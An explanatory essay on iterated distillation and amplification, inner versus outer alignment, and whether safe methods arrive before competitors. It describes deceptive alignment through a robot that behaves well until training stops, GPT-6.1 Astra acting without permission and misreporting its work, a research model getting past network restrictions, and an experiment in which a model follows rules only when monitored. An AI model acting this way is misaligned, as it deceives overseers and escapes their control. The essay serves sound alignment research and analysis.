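# Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Inner Alignment, and Whether the Method Would Arrive in Time

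## What are iterated distillation and amplification, and what is inner alignment?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training AI systems in rounds, which the researcher Paul Christiano developed in the second half of the 2010s. In each round, a person works with many copies of the current model to answer questions that neither could answer alone, and developers then train a new model to give the same answers. Would the problem of models learning the wrong goal during training delay IDA more than other ways of making AI safe? And could a system that can do what a human could do with a great deal of time lead to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that still tries to do what people want?

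### Why train a model this way

Developers need some signal to train a model on. In Go, a program can check who won, and for labelling photographs, people can supply the right answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where one person can neither do the task nor tell whether a model has done it well. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. A model could learn to copy human judgments about the designs, but those may be poor. It could learn from how real transit systems turned out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. In practice, developers pick a short-term proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and train hard on that. A model that gets good enough at raising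 reported satisfaction may end up manipulating the users.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes the same problem as a trade-off. If developers reward a model for the eventual consequences of its actions, it can find strategies that nobody has thought of, but it will be optimising a measure that is at least slightly wrong. If they train it to copy an expert, it mostly stays within known human behaviour, but it performs only at about the expert's level. IDA is an attempt to train models beyond the expert's level without the danger of rewarding them for consequences. Researchers now usually group it with debate between AI systems and a few other methods under the name "scalable oversight", as in the survey of related work in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026).

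### The loop

Call the person H and the model M. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question that is too hard to answer directly.
2. H splits it into easier subquestions and puts each one to a copy of M.
3. H reads the answers, asks more if necessary, and writes a final answer. H plus the copies of M is the amplified system, Amp(M). It is slow and expensive to run, but it answers better than M does alone.
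4. Developers train M to produce Amp(M)'s answer in one go, without the consultation. This is distillation.

Then H starts again with the improved M. H remains the same ordinary person while the assistants improve, a point readers of Cotra's summary have sometimes misunderstood.

The scheme does not require a good model at the start. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, M begins by answering at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions unaided. M learns to copy those answers. H can then handle slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, M learns to copy those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. Cotra's account starts with a model that is already nearly as good as H, which a commenter fairly called misleading.

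The "rounds" can overlap in practice. The 2018 system ran all its steps at the same time: it recorded H's decisions, trained a second model to predict them so that H need not answer every question, used that model to generate answers, and trained M on those answers. Christiano made the same point in his comments on Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), writing that the iteration should take exactly as long as ordinary machine learning training. If he is right, the loop itself does little to reduce date-competitiveness (how soon a team can build a system compared with its rivals), and any delay would have to come from elsewhere.

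The 2018 experiments used five small algorithmic puzzles. In one of them, M is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to predict where a given item ends up after k shuffles. To find where an item lands after 2k shuffles, H asks where it lands after k, then where an item starting at that position lands after another k. M learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. H had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per puzzle, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. The results are encouraging evidence that the training loop can be stable, which was a concern because M's training targets change whenever M does. But a hand-written program played the part of H, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose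 interesting real-world tasks.

The closest relative of IDA is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training the network to predict the search's choice then makes the next search stronger. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes the search as amplification and the training as distillation. Methods of this kind are called expert iteration.

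IDA differs from training a system to play Go, where every game has a winner and so provides an external measure of success. In IDA, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and weighs the replies. This is most of the method's appeal, because nobody has to write down a formula for good transit policy. But it also means that there is no final score to expose an error that H and M share.

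### Ten questions and an hour

A small calculation gives a feel for how fast the loop could climb. Suppose H has one hour for each question and may put ten questions to M in that time. Let T(n) be the hours of human work that M stands for after n rounds, and let the first model be a faithful copy of what H can do in an hour alone, so that T(0) = 1. Amp(M) then consists of H's own hour plus ten answers worth T(n) hours each. If distillation is perfect, the next model inherits the lot:

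T(n+1) = 1 + 10·T(n)

The first three rounds give 11, 111 and 1,111 hours. In general T(n) = (10^(n+1) − 1)/9, and after six rounds that comes to 1,111,111 hours, or about 556 working years of 2,000 hours. H never spends more than an hour on any question. (A model that starts out answering at random has T = 0 and needs one extra round to catch up.)

The sum rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that every task splits into pieces that H can manage with an hour and ten questions, and that those pieces split in turn, and so on. The second is that nothing is lost in copying. Nguyen states this second condition loosely as a > d, meaning that amplification has to add more ability than distillation takes away. In the ten-question case, the total depends heavily on the size of the loss. If half the value of each answer disappeared in every round of copying, six rounds would yield 19,531 hours,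 a little under ten working years. If nine tenths disappeared, they would yield seven hours.

On the first assumption, Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task among copies does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, M can still learn from Amp(M). They add that the copies can work one after another, which matters for tasks that do not divide into parallel jobs, and that copies trained only to solve the problem would avoid office politics. These points seem right and support the claim that M would keep improving, but they establish little about how fast. Six rounds of 10% improvement compound to about 77%, far short of a millionfold improvement.

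1,111,111 separate hours of work also differ from 556 years of one person's thought, because nobody in the process holds more than an hour's work in mind at once. The arithmetic can't show what a human could do with a great deal of time if it came only in one-hour slices.

### Imitation, approval and HCH

"Train M on Amp(M)" can mean two things. In the imitative version, developers train M to reproduce Amp(M)'s answers. In the approval-based version, M proposes an answer, Amp(M) rates it, and developers train M to get high ratings.

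Christiano has said he prefers to distil by approval, provided the person approving has AI help, since an unaided person could not follow what the model was doing. One good reason to prefer approval is that people often recognise good ideas they could not have produced. Another is that imitation runs into trouble once Amp(M) can do things that M is too small to copy, because the closest M can get to a brilliant answer may be a bad answer. However, a model under pressure to get high ratings may learn to give answers that are convincing but wrong. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, raises this worry and adds that the same pressure could push a model to hide things from the person inspecting it.

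The two versions also have different limits. If imitative training had unlimited time, data and model capacity, and M came to match Amp(M) perfectly, M would answer any question exactly as H would with M's help. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is an infinite tree of people in which H answers a question by consulting copies of H, who consult further copies, and so on. In the notation of the example, HCH is a solution of M = Amp(M). It has no finite size, because no positive number of hours satisfies T = 1 + 10·T.

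Christiano acknowledges that the definition doesn't always pick out a single machine. If H passes every question on unchanged, the tree of questions never ends and nothing gets answered, so many different machines, some of them bad, fit the description "whatever H would say with this machine". One repair is to let H ask only questions smaller than the one H was given, so that every branch reaches someone who can answer without help.

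Approval-based training does not in general lead to HCH. Hubinger describes its limit as a tree in which people alternate with models, with the newest models at the top. Each model tries to win the approval of the person below it, who consults an older model that does the same one level down. He thinks it would be very hard to guarantee anything about such a tree. There may be an exception if H rates each answer only by how close it comes to what H would have said. With HCH, one can at least reason about the parts, because they are all people.

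### Outer, inner and deceptive alignment

HCH specifies what we are training the model towards, but not what goal the trained model will have. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard names for these two problems.

A training objective is outer aligned if people would be happy with a model that fully achieved it. Training on reported user satisfaction fails this test. A model is inner aligned if it pursues the objective it was trained on, rather than some other goal that happened to score well in training. The 2019 paper's definition covers only models that run an internal search for good actions, which it calls mesa-optimizers, but most people, including Hubinger, have since used the term more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls roughly the same two failures "goal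 misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation".

A clear example of an inner alignment failure comes from a video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But on every training level, aiming for the coin and aiming for the end earned the same reward, and the agent learned to aim for the end.

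A small change to training fixed the problem in this case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over just the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. So more varied training can separate the intended goal from one that looks the same in training, provided somebody has thought of that other goal or happens to vary the right thing.

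Deceptive alignment is the version where variety may not help. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal, understands what its training rewards, and behaves well to protect that goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot runs five times, and training can alter it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training turns it into a robot that seeks A, and it reaches B only once. A robot that knew all this would instead go to A twice, until training stopped, and then go to B three times.

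This worked example stipulates the robot's knowledge and is not based on an experiment. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for a real model to pretend to be aligned. It must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, understand that training is selecting it and for what, and either expect the selection to end or find a way to end it. If any condition is missing, the model gains nothing by pretending. They leave open how likely all three are to hold at once. The CoinRun agent met none of them in any interesting sense, and it pursued the wrong goal openly.

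Alex Turner disputes the division into outer and inner alignment in an essay summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023). He argues that people need not capture everything they want in one objective and then get a model to care about exactly that objective, and that this two-step plan makes the job harder than it has to be. The division is still useful for discussing IDA, because the scheme helps much more with one half than with the other.

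### Which problem does IDA address?

In 2020 Jan Brauner wrote on the forum LessWrong that people had described IDA as the first comprehensive proposal for training safe AI, but that from his reading it dealt mainly with outer alignment and did not address inner alignment at all. He asked readers whether he was missing something.

In his reply, Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Brauner on the main point, that amplification is primarily a proposal for outer alignment. The ten-question example shows why. After three rounds, M stands for 1,111 hours of work, and training compares its answers with those of Amp(M). Suppose one model's goal is to say what H would say with help. Another model's goal is to keep H relying on it, and it has worked out that matching Amp(M) will achieve this. Both get the same score on the training questions, so the objective doesn't distinguish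 them, even if it is excellent. In the next round, H puts ten questions to whichever model training produced.

Cotra's summary has the same gap, stated as a requirement. The first property on her list is that distillation "robustly preserves alignment", meaning the scheme works if somebody solves the inner alignment problem at every round. A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post thought that making this step safe looked like the hardest part of the approach. Christiano has said he expects almost all of the difficulty to be in either amplification or distillation, but he hasn't committed to which.

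In his reply, Hubinger also noted that Christiano had discussed how one might tackle inner alignment in a setting like IDA. Hubinger pointed to his own write-up of relaxed adversarial training, in which developers train M directly to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the chance that M would act catastrophically. Another respondent added that one of Christiano's early proposals already lets the overseer look at the internal state of the model in training. If the overseer can learn enough from that internal state, it can detect a wrong goal. Learning enough is difficult, and Christiano treats it as a separate research problem, called informed oversight.

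Each of these suggestions uses the loop itself to check new models. Hubinger and colleagues had hinted at this in a footnote in 2019. To catch a model that hides its goal, one may need a checker that is better at finding problems than the model is at concealing them. If the checker is also a trained system, it needs a checker too, and this regress could continue forever. IDA offers a possible way out because the checker for each new model is H together with the previous model, which has passed its own check, and the chain goes back to H alone. Whether the chain is useful in practice depends on how each round would be checked and how much time that would take.

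A third respondent to Brauner made the general argument that people can use amplified systems they already trust to contain inner failures in the slightly stronger models that come next. He knew of no published experiments that had tried this. He was also unsure whether good enough amplified systems would exist before somebody built models dangerous enough to need them, and asked how anyone would find out in time if those systems would come too late.

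## What does it mean for an alignment scheme to come too late?

A method for training safe AI can work and still make no difference if somebody else builds a powerful unsafe system first. How long a safe project can be delayed without losing to its rivals depends on who they are and what gives one project an advantage over another. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes the ways a safe design can lose. In the comments, Kokotajlo and his readers discussed whether inner alignment would delay IDA more than it would delay other schemes, and whether IDA could lead to superintelligence.

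### Performance, cost and date

In Kokotajlo's terms, a system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if people can create it sooner than its rivals or not much later. All three are matters of degree. His example of a plan that is not date-competitive is the old idea of scanning the brains of trustworthy people and running them as software before anyone builds advanced AI by other means. The classic objection is that brain-inspired AI will probably come first.

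Which of the three matters most depends on how things unfold, and Kokotajlo sketched three scenarios.

In the scenario he calls FOOM, once a system reaches some level of performance, its ability rises and its cost falls very rapidly inside a single lab, enough to give the lab's owners a decisive advantage over everyone else. The outcome then depends almost entirely on who finishes first. A project whose system is twice as capable as its rival's, at half the price, loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

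In Gradual Economic Takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The most popular designs shape the future, so the outcome depends on cost and performance, and a difference of 100 days hardly matters.

In Final Conflict, several factions scheme against each other for almost a decade. The most far-sighted one wins, even against richer opponents, so each needs the best AI advisers it can get and hardly cares what they cost.

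Kokotajlo offered these as illustrations, not forecasts, and called his ratings of particular safety schemes "mere hot takes". He rated IDA decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. He thought that training state-of-the-art models to have human values would do very well on performance and pretty well on cost, but would be slow to get right. IDA looked best to him in the FOOM scenario, almost entirely because it was date-competitive. Its weaknesses would matter little there, because he thought it could reach the level of performance at which the rapid gains begin, and that the first project able to reach that level could raise the money to cover the extra cost.

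### The exchange in the comments

One commenter wrote that IDA's date-competitiveness would depend either on progress in inner alignment or on developers' willingness to bet that no inner alignment problem would occur, and on whether they won that bet. A team can always keep to the schedule by skipping the problem, but a version of IDA that anyone has good reason to trust has to wait for progress in inner alignment.

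Kokotajlo granted the point, but asked whether inner alignment isn't also a blocker for "every other alignment scheme too pretty much". The commenter mostly agreed, at least for schemes that train large neural networks. If they are right, the problem gives no reason to prefer another scheme to IDA. But IDA could still arrive too late, because if every careful project were a year late, a careless one would still finish first. Kokotajlo himself wrote in a later comment that what matters is how long a safety scheme takes relative to unaligned ones.

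The same commenter also doubted the low mark for performance, since IDA is meant to produce a system that can do any useful work a person could do with plenty of time. Kokotajlo replied that such a system would be substantially less capable than a full superintelligence, but that this was fine because it could help people solve the alignment problem and then build something better. The commenter accepted that there was a gap, since even a narrow system for predicting stock prices might beat a human with a lot of time by exploiting causal relations that are very hard to find. But the commenter thought humanity would probably be "out of the woods" if the world ever held trillions of safe systems as capable as a person with plenty of time, and nobody had made a catastrophic mistake before then. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, which is again about timing.

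Christiano responded to the low marks for cost and performance by saying that IDA aims to match unaligned systems on both "to within overhead of 10%", which may or may not be possible. He explained that the overhead depends on how much computing power goes into judging the model's attempts, compared with training it. The overhead might stay small if most of the training consists of learning how to act in some environment, because the overseer may then need to judge only a minority of attempts.

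The ten-question example from the previous section gives a rough idea of the sums. Suppose Amp(M) judges M's attempts, and each judgment takes ten calls to M that cost as much as one attempt each. Judging every attempt would multiply the computing bill by eleven. Judging one attempt in a hundred would add 10%. (This leaves out H's wages, and it assumes that M behaves no differently on the 99 attempts that nobody judges, which is an inner alignment assumption.)

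On timing, Christiano said only that it "depends on how fast you figure out how to do it". Kokotajlo replied that he had thought current versions of IDA weren't cost-competitive, and was glad to be wrong. He was then told that the best existing implementation would be neither competitive nor "scalably aligned", so his original view was right. The 10% was a goal for a finished method, and in 2020 nobody could say how many years of research it would take to get there from the existing implementation. Christiano has argued that running the loop may take no longer than ordinary training, but that doesn't help a team that doesn't yet know how to make the loop safe.

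Christiano usually treats cost and performance as a single quantity, because developers can mostly trade one for the other. Kokotajlo objected that the exchange rate varies greatly between scenarios. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in Gradual Economic Takeover, but to one percent in Final Conflict. How much a 10% overhead handicaps a developer therefore depends on the scenario. In FOOM, it matters only through the delay it causes. With a fixed stock of chips, 10% more computation adds ten days to a 100-day training run.

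Kokotajlo also came to doubt his own definition, unsure whether a date-competitive system should be one that "can be built" early or one that "is built" early. Suppose there are only a few major AI projects, all fairly responsible. An unsafe design might become possible first, and all of them might decline to build it and wait for a safer one. The safe design would then be too late under the "can be built" definition, even if it is the one that eventually gets built, but not under the "is built" definition, because nobody built the unsafe design first. Faster research would help a slow scheme under either definition, while an agreement to wait would help only under the "is built" definition.

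### Measuring delay against a lead

In the same discussion, Hubinger proposed a simpler division, which he set out in full two months later in his overview of 11 proposals. A training method has what he calls training competitiveness if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use it without completely losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Training competitiveness thus combines cost and date. Kokotajlo preferred to separate them, since some schemes are well specified but need enormous computing power, while others are cheap to run but vague, and would need a lot of tweaking and cautious testing.

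Hubinger's version has one clear advantage for judging whether IDA would be late, which is that it takes a team's lead into account. A delay of 100 days would wipe out a 30-day lead, but a team that is a year ahead would still be ahead. Hubinger also identified a way inner alignment could use up the lead. In the version of IDA with intermittent oversight, H and the previous model check each new model between periods of training. The method could fail to be training competitive if new models hardly ever pass, for example because training doesn't produce models transparent enough to inspect. That delay would have no set length, because it would last until somebody found a way to make the models transparent enough.

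At least one person has estimated the total delay. In a 2019 discussion under Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a commenter called Ofer supposed that OpenAI would need X years to build an artificial general intelligence as fast as it could on $10 million a year, then estimated how long it would need to build an aligned one by IDA. Ofer gave a 3% chance that it would take at most 1.1X, 5% for at most 2X, 30% for at most 10X and 60% for at most 100X. That leaves 40% for longer, or never. If X were two years, a project with a four-month lead could take about 1.17X before losing that lead, and Ofer's estimates would give it roughly a 3% chance of finishing in that time.

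These are one person's guesses, for a narrow version of IDA in which distillation uses only supervised learning plus whatever makes that learning safe. Ofer gave a general reason, that the best system people can get from a restricted kind of training they can trust will probably fall well short of the best they can get with no restrictions. Wei Dai, another participant, similarly thought that someone who optimises only for efficiency will probably end up with more of it than someone who also has to optimise for safety. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it gives only the direction of the difference, not its size. Ofer also quoted a 2017 estimate by Christiano, who thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as good as the state of the art in one kind of reinforcement learning. The two estimates differ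 less than they seem to, because Christiano's doesn't specify when this would happen.

### What alignment work has cost in practice

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, independently came up with a division much like Kokotajlo's, and Kokotajlo later wrote that he liked it somewhat more than his own. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written by Leike around the time of the first ChatGPT, divides the burdens of making a given model safer into performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (staff, computing and payments for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the time needed to turn a freshly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one).

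Leike measures a performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch supplier. Christiano had named the same figure as IDA's goal. The tax can also be negative. People who rated answers to OpenAI users' prompts preferred a version of InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to a raw GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Customers will pay for alignment when it makes a model more useful to them, but they can't see whether a model has the right goal, so they are unlikely to pay for that in the same way.

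Leike roughly guessed that the development tax on InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. His figures for time are the most relevant to IDA. The alignment work on GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, but by the time he wrote, the company could produce "a pretty good model" within three because it could reuse much of its data and code. The work went in sequence: staff collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, collected human comparisons between answers, trained a second model to predict those comparisons, used the second model to train the first further, and then had people evaluate the result. Most steps needed some debugging, and the delays added up.

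These numbers are now history, and Leike himself warned against extrapolating from them. At some point, he argued, the same techniques stop working on more capable models, so a faster version of the old pipeline does nothing for the schedule. Once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, developers need AI help to evaluate them, and the infrastructure for that was still under development. Evaluation with AI help is close to what H does in Amp(M). The fall from nine months to three therefore shows how quickly a team can speed up a method it already understands, whereas the inner alignment part of IDA is one that nobody had got working even slowly. (Leike also argued that high performance taxes would be tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research, though delays would not.)

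### How much of a lead is there in 2026?

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which companies sell access to, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months on its index of general capability. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains that Mozilla compared models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete half of the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

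In computer security the gap looks somewhat wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the leading open-weight model with earlier closed ones on an Epoch AI index of cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the estimate had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

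In the newest figures, from 3 December, Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days after proprietary frontier models open-weight models reached the same scores. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Kokotajlo chose his 100 days in 2020 as an illustration. By Raschka's measure, if a closed developer at the frontier made no progress for 100 days, an open-weight model would now catch up with it.

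AI also advances more in a few months than it used to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, guessed in *On Kimi K3* in July that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was about six months behind, and at least four. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI's four-month gap is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The margin among the leading closed developers looks thinner, though it is hard to express in months because the lead changes hands. In July, Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described competitors catching up with each new frontier model almost immediately, and rated a Chinese open-weight model above anything Google then offered for tasks such as creating software. On 3 September, OpenAI said its new GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models,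 according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

A "reasonable lead" in Hubinger's sense is now roughly three to seven months over the open-weight followers, and probably less over the nearest closed rival. Nine months of alignment work on a finished model, as with GPT-3, would use up all of that lead, and even three months would use up most of it.

These lags don't directly show how much time a leader has for safety work, for two reasons. First, the followers learn partly from the leaders, so a leader who held a model back would slow them too, by an amount that nobody has measured. Mowshowitz thought it clear, for example, that Kimi K3's developer had trained it in part on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. Second, being overtaken reduces safety only if the project that gets ahead is less careful. If it takes the same precautions, the slower developer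 loses customers but the world is no less safe.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The company planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards in internal tests.

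The successor was better at its work but worse at staying within bounds. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to stopping before it had finished a task, but it would also carry on without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression while it continued refining the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

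If GPT-6.2 counts as the replacement, the delay was between a few days and two months. The case shows that a company in a close race will sometimes accept a delay that long for the sake of alignment, which was far from obvious beforehand. OpenAI could bear the delay partly because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

The delay is much weaker evidence about IDA, partly because OpenAI only delayed a release, and GPT-6.1 Astra already existed. In a FOOM scenario, what matters is when a lab has the system, whether or not customers can use it. Another incident at OpenAI that month came closer to delaying a system's development. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train without internet access got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after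 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place, and a halt like that does delay the next system.

We also can't tell from this case whether the failure was one of inner alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra may have learned exactly what its training rewarded, if the training put too much weight on finishing the job and too little on asking first. That would be an outer alignment problem, which IDA is meant to help with. But a model that had learned some other goal could have failed the same tests in the same way. In either case testers could see the misbehavior, whereas a deceptively aligned model would have behaved well in the tests and been released in October as scheduled.

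News from the same month is also relevant to Kokotajlo's doubt about "can be built" and "is built". Rai reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. If the leading companies did slow down together, each could delay longer than its lead over the others suggests, although the open-weight developers a few months behind would have to slow down as well.

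OpenAI had to make this decision once, about one finished model. IDA with intermittent oversight would require such a decision every time developers replaced the model that H consults, and a failed check would delay every later round.

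## How can a wrong goal enter during distillation, and does it build up over the rounds?

Every new model needs inspection because distillation doesn't always pass on the right goal. Models with different goals can get the same training score. In the imitative version of IDA, that score is the imitation loss, which measures how far M's answers are from Amp(M)'s on a sample of questions. Even if the loss is zero, M might answer other questions differently from Amp(M).

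Suppose M matches Amp(M) on all but one question in a million, and training uses 100,000 questions. The chance that training includes none of the questions on which they differ is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. If people then ask M ten million questions a day, its answer will differ from Amp(M)'s about ten times a day.

That calculation assumes the odd questions are scattered at random. A model with a goal of its own might instead depart from Amp(M) only where it can tell that nobody is comparing the answers. Training questions never meet that condition, because training consists of comparing answers. A bigger sample would therefore help with random errors but do little about such a model.

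### Copies that do something extra

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this one of his main objections to IDA in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). Developers can usually check that a system does some task X, but they want a system optimised only for X. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and count its moves, but it is much harder to confirm that it doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals.

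A careless team can train only on X. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that the extra problems facing a careful team, including this one, would add two years to development. That is several times closed developers' current lead over open-weight ones.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem, because a perfect copy of a decent person has that person's properties and no others. Yudkowsky said this was why Christiano's thinking excited him, but he expected a perfect copy to be harder to build than a superhuman system. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar can't tell from those of Shūsaku, the nineteenth-century master, than one that would beat him. Similarly, a person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

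If he is right, developers would need a very powerful AI just to run the first faithful round, and they would have to trust it before IDA had given them any reason to. There would also be a risky period when somebody could build a dangerous AI but nobody could yet build one good enough at imitation.

How safe an imperfect copy is depends on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky thought that a copy known to differ from the original person only by having five fewer IQ points would be fairly safe from hidden additions. A copy that merely passes for the person in conversation offers no protection against anything a human judge would miss. A copy that is close to the person by some numerical measure could quickly lose its protection against hidden additions if a clever system chooses where the small differences fall.

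Christiano agreed with much of this in his replies to Yudkowsky. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He wanted copies that might make many mistakes, so long as the mistakes didn't come from a search for something harmful. A poor copy would then make the system less capable but leave it aligned. This would require informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer has some insight into how M reaches its answers, and ways to find the situations where M is most likely to behave badly. He called both hard, and said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

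Neither man thought a low imitation loss was enough. They disagreed about whether anyone could do the inspection that is also needed.

Christiano had earlier considered a way to get a faithful copy without looking inside the models. As Yudkowsky understood the idea, developers would train a million varied predictors of H, assuming that at least one was honest. They would find questions where the predictors disagreed, ask the real H, and discard the predictors that had been wrong. A clever dishonest predictor would shift very little probability towards bad answers, so exposing it would take a great many tests. Yudkowsky roughly estimated 14 million samples, each of them a person thinking for a day, and suspected that removing just one bad predictor might take that many. At 250 working days a year, that is 56,000 years of human work. Christiano thought that some tricky mathematics could reduce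 this to a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor, but by 2018 he had become pessimistic about the approach anyway and preferred to inspect the models.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how likely a wrong goal is. Yudkowsky has argued from evolution, which selected humans purely for spreading their genes and produced creatures with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to spread their genes. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano answered that nothing in evolution worked to prevent this, whereas developers can train on cases where the intended goal and its likely rivals would lead to different behaviour, or where the model seems to be unwatched. They can also use a system nearly as smart as the new model to design those cases. He also thought that training a model to accept correction is more like breeding an animal for docility than like breeding it to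 care about one precise thing. These seem to be fair objections to the analogy, but they don't show that the precautions would work against a model that recognises the cases as tests.

### Two policies with the same reward

An October 2026 experiment gives a concrete case of training that can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, four traits that they thought ordinary training could plausibly produce. The model was meant to want as much help as possible for all users over time, and to value its own continued operation as a means to that; to treat rules as means to an end; to act on realistic probabilities instead of worst cases; and to know how oversight works. The researchers instilled these traits with 11,298 synthetic documents and 718 example tasks, none of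 which showed the model behaving differently when watched.

They then used reinforcement learning on three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that conflicted with helping the user. A sales agent had to push the paid plan on customers who needed only the free one, a coding assistant had to skip error checks for users who didn't pay, and a question-answering assistant had to hand biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. A file in the working environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Every training session was monitored, so a model earned the same reward whether it always followed the rule or followed it only when watched.

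After training, the researchers compared how often the model followed the rule in monitored and unmonitored sessions. In the sales job the gap grew from 10 to 95 percentage points, in the coding job from 1 to 61, and in the question-answering job from 18 to 43. These are averages over four runs, and one coding run showed almost no gap. In 92–100% of monitored sessions, the model's written reasoning treated oversight as something to manage for the sake of its goal, up from 2–26% before. (The bad behaviour was rather kind. When nobody was watching, the sales agent recommended the cheaper plan.)

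The experiment shows that a reward that doesn't favour scheming can still strengthen an existing tendency to scheme. It is much weaker evidence that the tendency would arise by itself. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the four traits so that this behaviour would follow from them, and chose the task wording that best brought it out. A control model without the traits showed no such behaviour after the same reinforcement learning in two of the three jobs, and in the third it seemed to be following the rule for its own sake. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had started to shrink. The result reproduced fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on the Nemotron models. The behaviour also didn't carry over to a separate benchmark in which a model's task conflicts with its own survival.

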